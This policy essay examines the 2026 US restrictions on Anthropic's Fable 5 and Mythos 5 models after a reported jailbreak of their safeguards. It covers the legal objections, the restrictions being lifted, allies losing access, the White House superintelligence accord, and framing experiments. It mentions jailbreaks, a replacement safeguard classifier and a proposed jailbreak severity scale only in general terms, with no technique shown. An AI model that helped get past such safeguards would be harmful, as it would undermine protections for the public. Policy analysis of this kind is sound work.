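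The best case for the government is that, whatever those particular flaws allowed, an official who learns of one gap in the safeguards may reasonably fear wider ones. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and Anthropic had been saying since April that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. Anthropic also concedes in its statement that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, in some model eventually. But the same reasoning applies to every frontier model, as Jassy had told Bessent, and the government restricted only Anthropic's.

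The suspicion about China is harder to judge because officials published nothing to support it. According to the Washington Post's reporting, which Herrera and Nolan summarise, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and the company later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

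If that firm was the China-linked group, the order came too late to help, because Anthropic had already cut off the firm's access at the government's request. Anthropic also says officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. Officials may have had a worry about customers that they couldn't discuss openly, and used the jailbreak to act on it. This is a guess, but it would explain why such a small finding had such a large effect.

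### Who objected, and to what

Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. AI Village, one of the groups that drafted the letter, accepts that countries have a right to regulate AI companies, but asks in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) for a more grounded and transparent process. Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

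Lawyers doubted that the government had the power. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The order relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies, and an export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the law in this way. An AI company's customers normally use its model over the internet instead of receiving a copy, and the export rules do not control remote access.

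Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis for fearing military intelligence use, the technical evaluations behind the decision, and whether other public models had the same capability. Directive 203 would require an intelligence analyst to answer similar questions. The members wanted a reply by 26 June and offered to hear it in a classified session if necessary.

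### What the directive changed

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, according to his letter as Mint quotes it, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on how it releases them, and report malicious activity.

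Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure covers only one technique, and the new classifier interrupts more people doing ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so it didn't release its own account.

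Anthropic's wider promises may matter more. It said it would give government testers earlier access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with computing power and staff to help them. It also started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are, based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first criterion. With such a scale in June, officials could have compared the finding with others before deciding.

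The directive helped testing somewhat, but it was a poor way to limit release. It took the models away from defenders as well as attackers, and attackers could get the same help with those flaws elsewhere. The promises do not mention protecting the weights from theft. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatile controls undercut safety and governance around the world. That is a fair criticism of the process, though the promises might not exist without that process.

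### What happened to allies

The order made no exception for friendly countries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that losing the models had set back allies' cyber capabilities. The European Commission said security was a shared problem and measures should not discriminate against partners. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether Britain's growing dependence on American technology companies was a critical weakness in its national security. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the minister who replied talked about building British strengths and did not directly answer her question.

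UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Britain still lost access to the model. A longer dispute followed when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing one of its models before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

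Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times story, says that nobody had confirmed the suspicion. There is better evidence of an American request three weeks later, when, according to Politico's sources, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models with the institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior American official, who explained that "they’re American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet only weeks earlier, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either the policy was new, or it allowed the British to test models once the Americans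 had finished.

The White House had reversed itself by 11 October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher, citing The Telegraph, reports that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

This episode counts against the claim that security framing leads to more testing. CAISI was publishing nothing, which left UK AISI as the main government body still publishing detailed results, and the White House withheld models from UK AISI on the grounds that the models were American. If the worry was espionage, it's hard to see why a Five Eyes partner that had tested the earlier models had become a risk.

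### GPT-5.6 and the White House accord

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, but only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI had delayed the full launch at the government's request. Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes him as saying, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

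This was a better limit on release than the June directive. OpenAI had not yet sold the model widely, so nobody had to withdraw it, and some defenders could use it. But the restriction applied only to customers, so it did nothing to prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits the companies to less. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump said American developers should largely police themselves. Narayan prepared a speech for 12 October warning that the laboratories could not be left to do so. The outside auditor is the most promising part of the accord, but its value will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see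 and whether anyone outside the company learns the results.

### Did the framing cause these measures?

The timing suggests that demonstrated capability mattered more than framing. The Commerce Department had described its AI testing centre in national security terms since June 2025, but for nearly a year the administration put no limits on any release. Anthropic then announced Mythos in April 2026, and by the end of June there had been an executive order, the directive and the request to OpenAI.

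The administration had no public quarrel with OpenAI. On 17 June Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit, while Amodei sat across the room. Nine days later OpenAI was limiting its own model at the government's request, so dislike of Anthropic was probably not the whole explanation.

Officials' dislike of Anthropic may still explain why it got an ultimatum and OpenAI got a request. "They screwed us," an administration official told Axios. Another source thought the problem might come down to a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". The Axios article suggests that researchers can't assume officials weigh only evidence.

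The framing had a clearer effect on the kind of measure officials chose. People who see AI as a contest with foreign powers will naturally use export controls, which restrict access by nationality. The controls kept out British testers and Anthropic's foreign engineers, but would not have stopped an American criminal. The same framing had also delayed a safety measure. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump put off an earlier version of his executive order, which would have created a voluntary reporting system, because he did not want to threaten the American lead over China.

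Capability and framing are also hard to separate, because officials learn about capabilities from other people's descriptions. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by thezvi, observed that non-technical decision-makers had been hearing for months that models able to craft cyber attacks were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code. Much of that description came from Anthropic, which had persuaded officials of the danger. In June it failed to convince them that this particular jailbreak was not dangerous.

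### Experiments on framing

Unlike the policy record, experiments can change how an issue is described while keeping the facts the same. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one on AI in June 2018 and published it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told all 2,000 American adults in their survey that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents read nothing more, while others read a short news article that either urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or made a similar warning with an appeal to common humanity. All respondents were then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

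On average people weakly agreed with both ideas, and most of the articles made little difference, but the warning about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Because average agreement was weak to begin with, the absolute change may have been modest. The article urging investment did not noticeably increase support for it, possibly because everyone in the study, including the comparison group, had already read about an arms race. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding an argument to the race framing and could not measure the effect of the framing itself.

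Teresa Myers and colleagues tested a security frame for climate change, rather than AI, in *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012). They randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read an article that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to produce feelings that go with support for action, such as hope. The security article may have backfired by angering people who already doubted or dismissed the problem, a group that advocates often hope to win over with a security frame.

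The finding about anger is tentative because the researchers divided readers into six groups by their existing views, which left an average of about 63 people per article in each group. The researchers measured emotions, and an angry reader might still support a policy.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), a much larger study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. They showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. They did not test a national security frame. Their result suggests that a researcher can raise loss of control without making the public less concerned about misuse, but it may not hold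 for officials who have to divide a budget between the two.

None of these three studies tested officials. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both leaders and ordinary people, and found that scholars tend to exaggerate the differences between the two groups. So a public sample is probably a reasonable guide to which way a message would push an official who read it alone.

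A survey is a much worse guide to what the official would then do, because it asks only for an opinion, which people can give without consequence. Bessent and Lutnick had lawyers, an impatient intelligence agency and a history with the company, and they heard about the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive. Testing officials directly would also be difficult because there are so few. With 200 officials in two equal groups, an experimenter could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Zhang and Dafoe, with about 500 people in each group, could detect effects less than half that size, and still found that most of their messages had little effect.
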